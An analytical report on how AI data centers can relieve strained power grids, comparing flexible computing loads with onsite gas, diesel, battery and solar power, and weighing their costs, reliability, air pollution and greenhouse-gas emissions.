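Even where operators can pause their GPUs, they may lose too much money by doing so. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that inference can bring in $100 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing, at gross margins above 90%. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the revenue is about $11,400 per megawatt-hour.

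Electricity almost never costs close to what a busy inference company earns by using it. Texas regulators lowered the cap on wholesale prices from $9,000 to $5,000 per megawatt-hour in 2022. Suppose a data center with a steady draw of 100 megawatts cuts its power by 25% for three hours while the price is at the cap. It saves 75 megawatt-hours, worth $375,000, but if all its GPUs were serving paying customers, it loses about $860,000 in revenue. The cut would lose money even under the old cap. A busy inference company will therefore not pause because of high prices alone.

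The calculation applies only to work the company loses for good. If it can do the same work a few hours later on GPUs that would otherwise be idle, it keeps the revenue and pays less for electricity. Training brings in no money directly, but pausing it delays a lab's next model, and the lab could perhaps have used the same GPUs to serve customers.

In an earlier estimate, SemiAnalysis put the revenue of an AI cloud, which rents out GPUs, at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt-year, or $1,140 to $1,370 per megawatt-hour. If such a company paid the wholesale price for electricity, it would gain by shutting down whenever that price approached the cap. But its customer may be an AI lab that earns $11,400 from the same megawatt-hour and has a contract guaranteeing access to the GPUs. The cloud company would then save on electricity while the lab lost computing, and the contract would have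 to divide the cost between them.

A mild power cap can make sense even for inference. If it reduces power use by 20% and output by 5%, the operator loses about $2,850 in revenue for each megawatt-hour saved. That is a quarter of the loss from a full shutdown, and less than the top Texas price of $5,000. At that price, a cap is worthwhile only if output falls by less than 0.44% for every 1% of power saved. Deep cuts are unlikely to meet that condition, because output falls faster as the cap tightens.

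An earlier grid connection is a much stronger incentive to cut power than the price of electricity. If a one-gigawatt data center cut its power by 25% for 200 hours a year, it would lose at most $570 million in revenue at SemiAnalysis's rate. Waiting a year for a connection would cost it $100 billion. A developer could sensibly agree to such cuts in return for a faster connection, even though it would never make them for the wholesale price of electricity.

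A company might still prefer to meet the obligation with onsite power. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, which inference revenue could repay in 20 days. At that rate, companies have good reason to buy generators and keep their GPUs running.

### Could more computing become flexible?

Training may take up a larger share of capacity than Ember expects. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) reports that training still used most of AI's electricity at the start of the year and was growing about as fast as inference, because every lab wants to train the model that will earn next year's revenue. If training still uses most of AI's electricity in 2030, Ember's 13% for training implies that all AI work will take up less than 26% of data center capacity that year. This seems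 low, since electricity use at AI data centers grew about three times as fast as at data centers generally in 2025. If AI reached half of capacity and training were half of that, training's share would be 25%.

Inference may also become less urgent. A person using a chatbot needs an answer at once, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may work for hours on a program or a report that nobody will read until morning. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered half-price processing to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. In one of their four job mixes in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues treated all the inference as work they could slow by 10% to 50%.

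Some agent work will stay urgent. A programmer may be waiting for the result, and delays at each step can add up to a long wait when an agent takes hundreds of steps in sequence. Companies short of GPUs will also want to keep them busy at night, which leaves less capacity to catch up on postponed tasks.

The table below shows how far each change could raise Ember's estimate. Its shares are illustrative, except for Ember's own and the 40% cut achieved in London.

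| Assumption | Share of capacity that can shift |
|---|---|
| Ember's estimate | 3% |
| Operators can cut the power used for training by 40% | 5% |
| Training doubles to 26% of capacity | 6% |
| A fifth of capacity does non-urgent work outside training, and can cut its power by 25% | 8% |
| All three changes together | 15% |

With all three changes, load shifting would provide about five times as much relief as Ember estimates. In the seven markets where Ember expects it to reduce peak demand by less than 0.6%, the maximum reduction would rise to about 3%. Operators would need to cut training deeply, find a large amount of other work that can wait, and persuade the customers for both kinds of work to accept delays during the same few hours.

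## How does onsite power relieve the grid, and for how long?

Onsite power relieves the grid for as long as the equipment can carry the load. That may be ten minutes for emergency batteries or months for gas engines on a reliable pipeline. Operators cannot always use equipment they already own, because a permit may forbid its use or they may need to save it for an outage.

The table's start-up times for gas plants come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report. The figures for diesel generators and UPS batteries are typical industry values.

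| Equipment | From cold start to full output | How long it can run | What limits its use for relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative gas turbine | 5 to 10 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Gas supply, air permit, hot weather |
| Gas engine | About 10 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Gas supply, air permit, servicing |
| Industrial gas turbine | About 20 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Gas supply, air permit, hot weather |
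| Combined-cycle gas plant | 30 minutes or more | As long as gas arrives | Slow start, gas supply, air permit |
| Fuel cells | Unpublished, probably slow | As long as gas arrives | Slow start, gas supply |
| Backup diesel generator | Under a minute | One to three days on stored fuel | Permitted hours, loss of backup |
| UPS battery | Immediate | 5 to 15 minutes | Tiny store, loss of backup |
| Larger battery | Under a second | Usually 2 to 4 hours | Recharging |
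| Solar panels with a battery | Under a second, from the battery | Until the battery is empty | Land, dark winter days |

### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines run at lower temperatures, which makes them cheaper to maintain but slower to start. A combined-cycle plant uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It gets 50% to 80% more electricity from the same gas, but the steam equipment takes longer to start. Gas engines work like car engines and produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts each.

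Grid operators can usually forecast an evening peak hours ahead, which leaves time to start any of these plants. Start-up time matters more when a power station fails without warning. In the London trial, Emerald AI's software cut a small cluster's draw by 30% within 40 seconds, long before a cold gas engine could have taken over. An operator could keep a turbine ready by running it at low output, but the combustion systems that keep a modern turbine's pollution low only work above about half of its maximum output, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

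A gas plant also needs the right fuel contract. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company reserves capacity for a set daily quantity of gas, but under an interruptible one, it can cut deliveries when the pipeline is busy, often on cold evenings when homes need gas for heating. Operators can prepare for these cuts by storing liquefied gas or buying generators that also burn diesel.

American air permits are based on the pollution a plant would emit if it ran at full output all year. Above 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, most gas plants need a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 250 megawatts of fairly clean generators would emit about 241 tons if they ran all year, but less than 3 tons in 100 hours of peak use.

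A developer can therefore avoid the full review by accepting a legal limit on running hours, but the limit may be too low for a long shortage. A plant limited to 100 hours, for example, could not cover the 131 hours a year in the rule that Agora Energiewende modelled. Raising the limit later triggers the full review.

Running onsite generators only during grid peaks causes little wear. A Caterpillar gas engine needs its first big overhaul after about 20,000 hours, which is two and a half years of near-constant running or 200 years at 100 hours a year. Heat is more of a problem, because turbines produce less power in hot weather, and the grid in the American Southwest peaks on hot afternoons. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 200-megawatt data center that would otherwise need nine 30-megawatt turbines, including spares, would need ten or eleven there.

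Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The main supplier, Bloom Energy, does not publish start-up times, and Pandey and colleagues infer that its fuel cells start too slowly for emergency backup. A fuel-cell plant would therefore relieve the grid mainly by running all year. Fuel-cell plants are easier to permit because they emit few of the pollutants that trigger a full review. Texas authorized one proposed 560-megawatt plant in 26 days.

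### Diesel generators and UPS batteries

Most data centers already have enough diesel generators to run their servers during a power cut. Using them to relieve the grid requires no new equipment, but air permits usually classify them as emergency generators and limit the hours a year they can run for tests and other non-emergency use.

Governments can ask data centers to run their backup generators in a crisis. During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to do this to free up grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

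While the diesels carry the load, the data center can fall back on the grid if a generator fails, provided the grid still has power. But operators are running the diesels because the grid is under strain. A long event also drains the fuel tanks, leaving the data center with less protection until tankers refill them.

UPS batteries hold too little energy to cover a peak. At a 100-megawatt data center, ten minutes of storage is about 17 megawatt-hours. Using that energy over a three-hour peak would reduce the draw by less than 6 megawatts and leave the servers without protection if the power then failed. UPS batteries are better suited to emergencies that last a few minutes, while power stations elsewhere start up.

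Some new AI data centers have neither onsite generation nor UPS systems. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft chose a site near reliable grid power in Atlanta so that it could omit both for its GPUs. Those GPUs can relieve the grid only by doing less work.

### Larger batteries and solar power

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts and has a battery that can deliver 100 megawatts and store 400 megawatt-hours. If the evening peak lasts from five to nine o'clock, a full battery can supply the whole data center for those four hours. If the operator keeps an hour's supply in reserve for a power cut, the battery can relieve the grid for only three hours.

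A winter shortage from five in the evening to five in the morning is much harder to cover, because the data center needs 1,200 megawatt-hours. The battery could supply all the power until nine o'clock, but the data center would then draw its full 100 megawatts from the grid for the remaining eight hours. Alternatively, the battery could supply 33 megawatts for all twelve hours, and a gas generator could supply the other 67.

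The battery must then recharge. If it loses 10% of the energy put into it, replacing 400 megawatt-hours takes about 444 megawatt-hours from the grid. A data center with a 100-megawatt grid connection could not recharge the battery while its servers used all of that power. With a 120-megawatt connection, it could draw an extra 20 megawatts for the 20 hours until the next evening's peak. The battery would then store 360 megawatt-hours, enough to relieve the grid for 3.6 hours on the second evening. During a long cold spell, the extra 20 megawatts might also worsen an overnight shortage.

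*Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* describes batteries as fully flexible because they can charge when power is abundant and cover the load when the grid is strained. This helps during a daily peak, but less during a shortage that lasts several days.

A battery can also make a gas plant respond faster. Supplying 100 megawatts for the ten minutes that gas engines need to start takes only about 17 megawatt-hours of storage. Liberty Energy, which supplies power plants to data centers, says its clients' batteries have, on average, half the power capacity of their gas generators. A Tesla employee quoted in Latitude Media's *Data centers are beginning to embrace batteries for onsite power* says longer waits for turbines also make batteries more attractive.

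Solar panels can recharge a battery without using the grid. A small data center in Sparks, Nevada, run by Crusoe and Redwood Materials, has 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

If the Nevada panels average a quarter of their maximum output, they can supply a steady load of about 3 megawatts, and full batteries could run it for 21 hours. At the same proportions, a 100-megawatt data center would need 400 megawatts of panels and 2,100 megawatt-hours of batteries. It could get through a twelve-hour shortage on full batteries, but several dark winter days in a row would drain them.

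### Moving from the grid to onsite power and back

A data center with gas engines that can run alongside the grid would typically switch as follows:

1. The grid operator tells the data center when to reduce its draw.
2. The data center starts its engines and matches their voltage and frequency to the grid's. Connecting an engine that is out of step can damage it.
3. It connects the engines while the grid is still supplying the servers, then raises their output over several minutes. As the engines go from zero to 100 megawatts, the draw from the grid falls from 100 megawatts to zero.
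4. It stays connected with almost no draw, or opens a switch and runs as an "island", separate from the grid.
5. When the event ends, an islanded data center matches its supply to the grid again and reconnects. It then reduces the engines' output gradually as the grid takes over.
6. It recharges its batteries and refills any fuel tanks.

Many backup diesel systems cannot run alongside the grid. They disconnect first, and the UPS batteries carry the servers until the diesels take over.

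Staying connected to the grid is safer for the servers, because the grid immediately replaces any power an engine fails to deliver. A data center disconnected from the grid has to balance its own supply and demand, which is difficult when thousands of GPUs start and stop together. At xAI's Colossus data center, power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the swings.

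Islands that run only on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells may also need extra machines to make their short-circuit protection work. In a short circuit, an engine or turbine can deliver five to ten times its normal current, enough for ordinary safety equipment to detect the fault and cut it off. The electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit the surge to about twice the normal current or less.

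Returning data centers to grid power also needs planning. If 20 data centers of 100 megawatts each switched back at the same moment, demand would jump by 2 gigawatts, plus whatever their batteries drew to recharge. The grid operator can avoid this by bringing them back one at a time.

### What counts as relief?

The size of the relief depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the onsite power. In the earlier example, the grid has a peak of 40 gigawatts and a proposed data center would add 1 gigawatt. The last column in the table compares each outcome with what the grid company had planned to supply to that data center.

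| How the data center gets power | Peak demand on the grid | Relief compared with a peak of 41 GW | Relief compared with the grid company's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid all year | 41 GW | None | None |
| Grid most of the year, onsite power at the peak | 40 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Onsite power all year | 40 GW | 1 GW | None |
| Developer never builds it | 40 GW | 1 GW | None |

Compared with a data center that takes all its power from the grid, a year-round onsite plant provides 1 gigawatt of relief, the same as canceling the project. If the baseline is the grid company's plan, only switching to onsite power at the peak removes any load. The year-round plant still lets the data center open without raising the peak, but it does not free capacity for other customers.

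If the grid company plans for a peak of only 40 gigawatts, the data center has to switch every time. If it fails to, the grid is short by 1 gigawatt.

The baseline also affects Ember's Texas result. The 2.7 gigawatts count as relief only if the two campuses would otherwise draw that power from the grid. If their own generators already supplied 1.5 gigawatts all year, switching at the peak could remove at most another 1.2 gigawatts. That would reduce onsite power's advantage over load shifting from almost five times as much relief to 2.2 times.

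One of those campuses, Stargate Abilene, has ten gas turbines with a total capacity of 360 megawatts, according to Pandey and colleagues. The turbines were an early example of "bridge power", which runs a data center until its grid connection is ready and then becomes backup. At first, they keep load off the grid. Once the connection opens, the campus adds to grid demand, and the turbines can take some of that demand off the grid during a peak. To reach Ember's 2.7 gigawatts, the two campuses would need much more onsite power than Abilene's original turbines provide.

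Sharing an existing power station creates a different baseline problem, because the data center uses power that would otherwise be available to other customers. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County. When the data center runs at full power, the plant has only 339 megawatts left for other customers. In an emergency, the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of being told to.

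The grid then has 760 megawatts more than on an ordinary day under the new arrangement, but no more than it had before the data center arrived, when the whole plant was available to it. The rule only prevents the data center from making an emergency worse.

When a data center switches to onsite power at the peak, the relief to the grid can be measured in two ways. Suppose the data center has a 1-gigawatt connection but usually draws 700 megawatts. Switching removes 700 megawatts of demand from the grid that evening. A dependable promise to switch at every peak could free the full gigawatt that the grid company had reserved for it.

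### When onsite power fails

Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with a 1,200-megawatt onsite plant. If the data center is allowed to import 1,000 megawatts from the grid, a complete plant failure could suddenly add its full load to the grid. The grid operator would need enough reserves and network capacity to supply that load, even if the data center hardly ever used them.

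An import limit of 250 megawatts protects the grid better. If the plant fails completely, the data center has to find other power for the remaining 750 megawatts or cut its computing. Power caps work within seconds, so load shifting could cut part of that load while batteries briefly carried the rest.

Spare generators make a complete failure less likely. Suppose a data center needs ten 10-megawatt engines to replace its draw, and each has a 5% chance of failing to start. With ten engines, the chance that all start is 60%. With twelve, the chance that at least ten start is 98%. Many small engines are therefore more dependable than one large turbine, but they need more maintenance.

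The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time on average, so a typical customer has about six hours of outages a year. Some developers of islanded data centers plan to have enough power 99% or 99.9% of the time, which leaves them short for 88 or 9 hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues find that some of these developers want a grid connection later as backup. The grid company then has to be ready to supply a data center that runs on its own power nearly all year.

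These calculations assume that breakdowns are independent. If five data centers each have a 5% chance of losing their onsite power during a peak, the chance that all five lose it is about three in ten million when the failures are independent. That chance rises to one in twenty if all five depend on the same pipeline and it causes every failure.

Texas had a failure of this kind in February 2021. Extreme cold froze gas wells and power plants while people needed more electricity for heating. Power cuts also stopped some equipment that supplied gas to power plants. The grid operator had to cut off customers for almost three days. A four-hour battery would have covered only a small part of that time, and onsite gas generators could have lost their fuel along with the grid's power plants.

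Switching to onsite gas can make a gas shortage worse. A 100-megawatt onsite turbine without a steam stage burns enough gas to produce 150 to 180 megawatts at a combined-cycle plant, based on the efficiency gain that Pandey and colleagues report. If the grid has idle combined-cycle plants and lacks only the gas to run them, running the onsite turbine instead reduces total electricity supply by 50 to 80 megawatts. Onsite generators that burn stored diesel avoid this problem until the diesel runs out.

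### How much onsite power are developers building?

Developers have announced far more onsite power than they have built. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted about 90 gigawatts at 59 planned or operating US data centers in June 2026. Thomas runs Cleanview, which tracks energy projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. Between June and October, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to Thomas's update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026).

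| US onsite power for data centers | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced projects | About 90 GW | More than 100 GW |
| Under construction | About 1.1 GW | About 4 GW |
| Operating | About 2 GW | Just under 4 GW |

By October, operating capacity had passed the roughly 3 gigawatts Thomas had expected by the end of the year. But plants running or under construction still made up less than a tenth of the announced total.

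The total of about 40 gigawatts that EcoPortal reports for Texas is also a count of announcements. It is plausible given the national figures, because Martinez and Ngo (2026), in *Report shows Texas to lead nation in data center power plants*, report that the state would have nearly half of the power plants planned for US data centers. An earlier count in pv magazine, from the start of 2026, was 20.6 gigawatts.

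*U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), a report from the research group Global Energy Monitor, gives a higher figure of 77 gigawatts for Texas. That figure covers only gas plants, but it includes plants that are not behind the meter if they are built mainly for data centers.

Very little of the Texas capacity was operating in mid-2026. Of the 2 gigawatts then running nationwide, xAI's sites near Memphis accounted for 1,498 megawatts. That left at most about 500 megawatts for Texas, or a little over 1% of the 40 gigawatts announced. Companies continue to sign new deals. In December, the generator company ERock agreed to supply a 486-megawatt Texas campus (Proctor, 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*).

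Many announced plants will probably never run. In Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*, Thomas estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached commercial operation. At that rate, Texas would get 12 of its 40 planned gigawatts. Data center developers may do better because they can pay more for equipment, but Martos finds that more than half of the gas projects tied to data centers have not named a turbine or engine manufacturer.

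SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) project that US data centers could have more than 40 gigawatts of onsite power by 2028, and that onsite power will supply well over half of new data centers from that year. This national projection is unrelated to the 40 gigawatts announced in Texas. By September, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, which are stronger evidence than announcements.

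To meet the projection, operating capacity would have to grow about tenfold between October 2026 and the end of 2028. Thomas expected 5 to 13 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2027. Even at the top of that range, at least 27 gigawatts more would have to start running in 2028.

These totals are only roughly comparable because some measure the capacity of the generators and others measure the capacity of the servers they support. At Stargate Frontier, VoltaGrid planned 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of servers, since cooling also needs power and some engines are spares. Counting all 2.3 gigawatts would overstate the possible grid relief, because the data center would never draw that much.

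Much of the new capacity is also meant to run all year. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* reports that the developer of the Kilby plant in West Texas plans two combined-cycle turbines and 15 faster simple-cycle turbines to give data centers uninterrupted power as their demand changes. Such plants may later change roles, because most companies that promote off-grid data centers admit they eventually want a grid connection, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. The generators could then serve as backup during peaks, unless the owners move them to another site.

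## What do the two options do to bills and emissions?

Ember's factor of five is a ratio of gigawatts and doesn't account for cost or emissions, which depend mainly on how many hours the onsite equipment runs. A gas turbine that replaces grid power for 100 hours a year burns about 1% as much gas as the same turbine running all year. Many American developers plan to run their gas plants all year, at least until they get a grid connection, and most published estimates of cost and emissions assume year-round operation.

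### What year-round gas power costs

RMI, an American research group that promotes clean energy, puts the full cost of onsite gas power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour. Jesse Cohen of RMI says in Heatmap's *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026) that this could be 50% to 100% more than grid electricity, which implies a grid price of roughly $65 to $85. Large, efficient turbines have long waiting lists, so developers buy smaller, less efficient machines, including repurposed jet engines, and they also need spares. S&P Global (2026), which modelled a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas, notes that the operator takes on the financial and reliability risks of running a power plant.

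*The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) gives RMI's full argument that connecting to the grid is cheaper and cleaner, and that better policy could make it fast enough to compete with onsite gas.

Developers reply that waiting costs them more than expensive electricity. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* estimates that data centers earn $9 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, and that the extra cost of onsite gas is 2% to 6% of revenue. Six percent of the lower figure and 2% of the higher both come to about $0.5 million a year per megawatt, or $60 per megawatt-hour. This is close to the middle of the range calculated from RMI's numbers, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much the extra cost matters, since they roughly agree on its size.

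At those rates, a 100-megawatt data center that opens a year early takes in $900 million to $2.5 billion in revenue during that year and pays about $50 million extra for power. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of onsite gas, because it counts revenue rather than profit and because a developer that expects a delay can put off buying chips. But many developers have already ordered the equipment, borrowed the money and promised customers a delivery date.

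A grid connection also carries financial risk. According to SemiAnalysis, developers often have to post large deposits or sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for power whether or not they use it. In many cases the utility faces no penalty if it connects them late.

### Emissions if developers build every announced plant

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, estimates that if developers built and ran all the gas plants announced for US data centers, the plants would emit 345 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, equivalent to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

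The 345 million tons and the 10% probably measure different things. American power plants emit roughly 1.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, and 345 million is 23% of that. The 10% makes sense if BloombergNEF subtracted what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers. The net increase would then be about 150 million tons, and the onsite plants would emit about 75% more than the grid would have.

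BloombergNEF compiles its list of projects from permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). In August, Bloomberg used that data to estimate that the plants would raise US power emissions by about 20%. Fortune (2026) reports that Bloomberg assumed 126 gigawatts of plants that burn gas at the rate of a typical single-cycle generator, which has no steam stage, and run at 60% to 100% of full output. Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* gives the total as 318 million metric tons at industry-standard running rates. Bloomberg's estimate seems to count everything the plants emit, which would explain why its percentage is twice as high as BloombergNEF's in November.

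The capacity behind the November estimate is less clear. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) attributes 165 gigawatts of the global total to the United States, but Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026) reports 115 gigawatts alongside the same 345 million tons. At 60% of full output, 115 gigawatts would emit about 570 kilograms per megawatt-hour, which is plausible for simple turbines. For 165 gigawatts to emit the same tonnage, the plants would have to be much more efficient, at only 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour, or run for fewer hours.

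Many of these plants will never run. In its US data center outlook, BloombergNEF matched only 56% of an announced 124 gigawatts to a target start date. Developers have historically completed 30% of proposed US gas plants. At that rate, the net increase would fall from 10% of power-sector emissions to 3%. Cleanview counts 4.9 gigawatts in operation and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, according to Newsroom America. Those plants alone would account for a net increase of nearly 2% if they emit as much per gigawatt as the 115-gigawatt total.

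The Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental watchdog, has a much higher estimate: nearly 662 million tons a year from at least 74 plants, according to Clean Energy Group (2026), an advocacy organization. Wittenberg (2026), in *US data center power plants’ emissions could rival Australia’s, report says*, describes the watchdog's figure as what the announced projects could emit. If the watchdog relied on air permits, which are generally based on full output all year, that would explain much of the gap between the estimates.

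### Is grid power cleaner?

In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) compares onsite generators with average grid power. He counts the carbon dioxide from burning gas and the methane that leaks from wells, pipelines and engines. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. He assumes that 2.3% of gas production leaks before it reaches the generator and that another 2.8% of the gas passes through an engine unburned.

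| Onsite equipment | Emissions compared with average grid power | Share of planned off-grid data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | About 740 kg per MWh, up to 80% higher | 34% |
| Simple-cycle turbines | About 705 kg per MWh, at least 63% higher | 46% |
| Fuel cells | 7% to 10% higher | 14% |
| Combined-cycle plants | 7% to 10% higher | Almost none |

The shares are rough because developers have named their equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity. Leaks are also hard to measure, but even counting carbon dioxide alone, engines and turbines emit 31% to 63% more than the grid. The result is also consistent with the 75% gap implied by BloombergNEF's two figures.

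Hausfather repeated the comparison for seven places where off-grid data centers are concentrated, using local grid data and leakage rates. In six of them, engines and simple turbines emitted 36% to 95% more than the grid. The exception was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60% of the electricity and onsite gas emitted about as much as the grid average.

But a new data center's demand is met mostly by coal and gas plants generating more, not by the grid's average mix, because wind and solar farms already produce as much as the weather allows. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that if data centers grow faster than in its baseline, existing coal and gas plants will meet 55% to 85% of the additional demand in 2030, because developers can add little new capacity by then.

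A grid-connected data center's emissions depend heavily on which plants supply the extra electricity. A coal plant emits about 1,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a combined-cycle gas plant about 400. If gas plants supply 55% of the extra electricity and clean sources supply the rest, the data center causes about 220 kilograms per megawatt-hour. If coal supplies 85%, it causes 850 kilograms, more than the 500 to 600 from a simple onsite turbine. The grid's emissions advantage over onsite power is therefore uncertain for the next few years.

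The grid's emissions advantage over onsite gas should grow over the life of a gas plant. Rhodium Group finds that by 2035 there is time to build new power stations for the extra demand, and wind and solar can supply more of it under favorable conditions. An off-grid turbine emits as much in its fifteenth year as in its first. Rhodium's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) scores ways of powering a data center by their effect on the shift to clean energy. The best option is a grid connection combined with a contract for new geothermal or nuclear power. A grid connection without such a contract does much less for the shift.

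Grids outside the United States can be much dirtier. BloombergNEF warns that faster grid connections can increase fossil-fuel use in emerging markets that rely heavily on coal, unless clean capacity grows too.

### Why temporary plants may keep running

BloombergNEF warns that plants meant to run only until a grid connection arrives may keep running long afterward, because doing so may make economic sense. By then the owner has already paid for the plant, so only the running costs matter.

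Suppose a turbine burns 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour and gas costs $4 per MMBtu. Fuel then costs $40 per megawatt-hour, and maintenance might add $10. Before construction, the developer compares a full cost of at least $100 per megawatt-hour with a grid price of $65 to $85, so the grid looks cheaper. Once the plant is built, the owner compares only the $50 for fuel and maintenance with the grid price, which makes running the plant look cheaper. The owner would save money by switching to the cheapest grid power only if gas cost more than $5.50 per MMBtu.

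A carbon price could reverse that choice. Hausfather's figures imply that engines and turbines emit about 300 kilograms more per megawatt-hour than the average grid, so a price of $100 a ton would add about $30 per megawatt-hour to the cost of staying off the grid. It would hardly affect the decision to build the data center, because a data center earning $9 million per megawatt-year takes in more than $1,000 for every megawatt-hour it uses.

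### Running generators only at the peak

Using onsite power only during extreme events, as in Ember's Texas case, causes far less pollution than using it all year. At Hausfather's rate, a 100-megawatt turbine plant emits about 7,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases if it runs for 100 hours, compared with more than 600,000 if it runs all year. The net increase in emissions is smaller still, because the grid is often running simple turbines too at peak demand.

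Cost is the bigger problem. An off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. If the owner has to recover 10% of that each year, the plant costs $500 million a year before fuel. That adds $57 to each megawatt-hour if the plant runs all year, but $5,000 if it runs for only 100 hours. A plant for peak use would cost less because it needs fewer spares, but even half of $5,000 is far above the normal price of electricity. Either price is still less than the roughly $11,400 that a busy inference company would lose by idling its chips for the same megawatt-hour. The owner of a former bridge plant may have already recovered its cost, in which case peak use costs little more than the fuel.

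Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* models this trade-off for California. When few data centers have to avoid the peak, the cheapest choice is equipment with a low purchase price and expensive fuel, such as emergency diesel generators that run for a handful of hours. The first data centers only have to avoid the highest peaks. As more join, the cost rises because the later ones have to stay off the grid for longer, and burning diesel for that many hours becomes expensive.

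### Air pollution from diesel generators

Most data centers already have diesel generators, so using them to relieve the grid costs little more than the fuel, roughly $300 per megawatt-hour at $4 a gallon. The main drawback is local pollution. Diesel exhaust contains fine soot, which damages the heart and lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help form ozone in sunlight. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies the exhaust as a cause of cancer.

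Emergency generators are especially dirty because American regulators assume they will seldom run. The Environmental Protection Agency lets a large emergency diesel generator emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. A large new generator for regular use may emit only 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides, and meeting that limit usually requires a catalyst in the exhaust. The soot limits are 0.2 grams for the emergency generator and 0.03 grams for the regular one.

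At those limits, 100 megawatts of emergency diesels running for 100 hours would emit up to 70 tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. The fairly clean gas generators in SemiAnalysis's permit example would emit about one ton of nitrogen oxides for the same output. Fitting catalysts to the diesels would cut their nitrogen oxides to about 7 tons.

Data centers cluster, which concentrates their exhaust. If 20 sites of this size in one county ran their diesel generators for 100 hours, they could emit 1,400 tons, much of it near ground level and close to homes. Summer peaks make this worse because heat and sunlight speed up ozone formation. It was during this kind of weather, in July 2026, that the federal government asked East Coast data centers to run their backup generators.

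Gas plants that run all year emit less per megawatt-hour but operate for far more hours. The Environmental Integrity Project estimates that the planned plants would release 44,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Clean Energy Group. Clean Energy Group also cites a study that attributed up to 33 premature deaths over five years and up to $99 million a year in health costs to emissions from one Virginia data center with onsite gas turbines. The developer's electricity price does not include such costs.

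### Load shifting can make coal plants busier

Load shifting burns no fuel at the data center, but it changes which power stations run. *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, MIT, 2026) examines this effect in three regions that together are expected to have 82% of US data center demand in 2030. It uses GenX, a computer model that finds the cheapest combination of power plants to build, close and run over a representative year. The study compares data centers that draw constant power with ones that can move up to 20% of their demand by as much as 24 hours.

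| Region | Wind and solar share | Largest cost saving | Largest change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 5% | 40% lower |
| Western states | 33% | 2% | 3% higher |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 4% | 3% higher |

Shifting work lowers costs everywhere because flatter demand requires fewer plants that run only at the peak. The effect on emissions depends on which plants power the postponed work. In Texas, data centers move work to windy hours, which makes new wind farms more profitable and leads coal plants to close. In the Mid-Atlantic, the postponed work first uses up the available solar power, and after that the cheapest supply is often coal.

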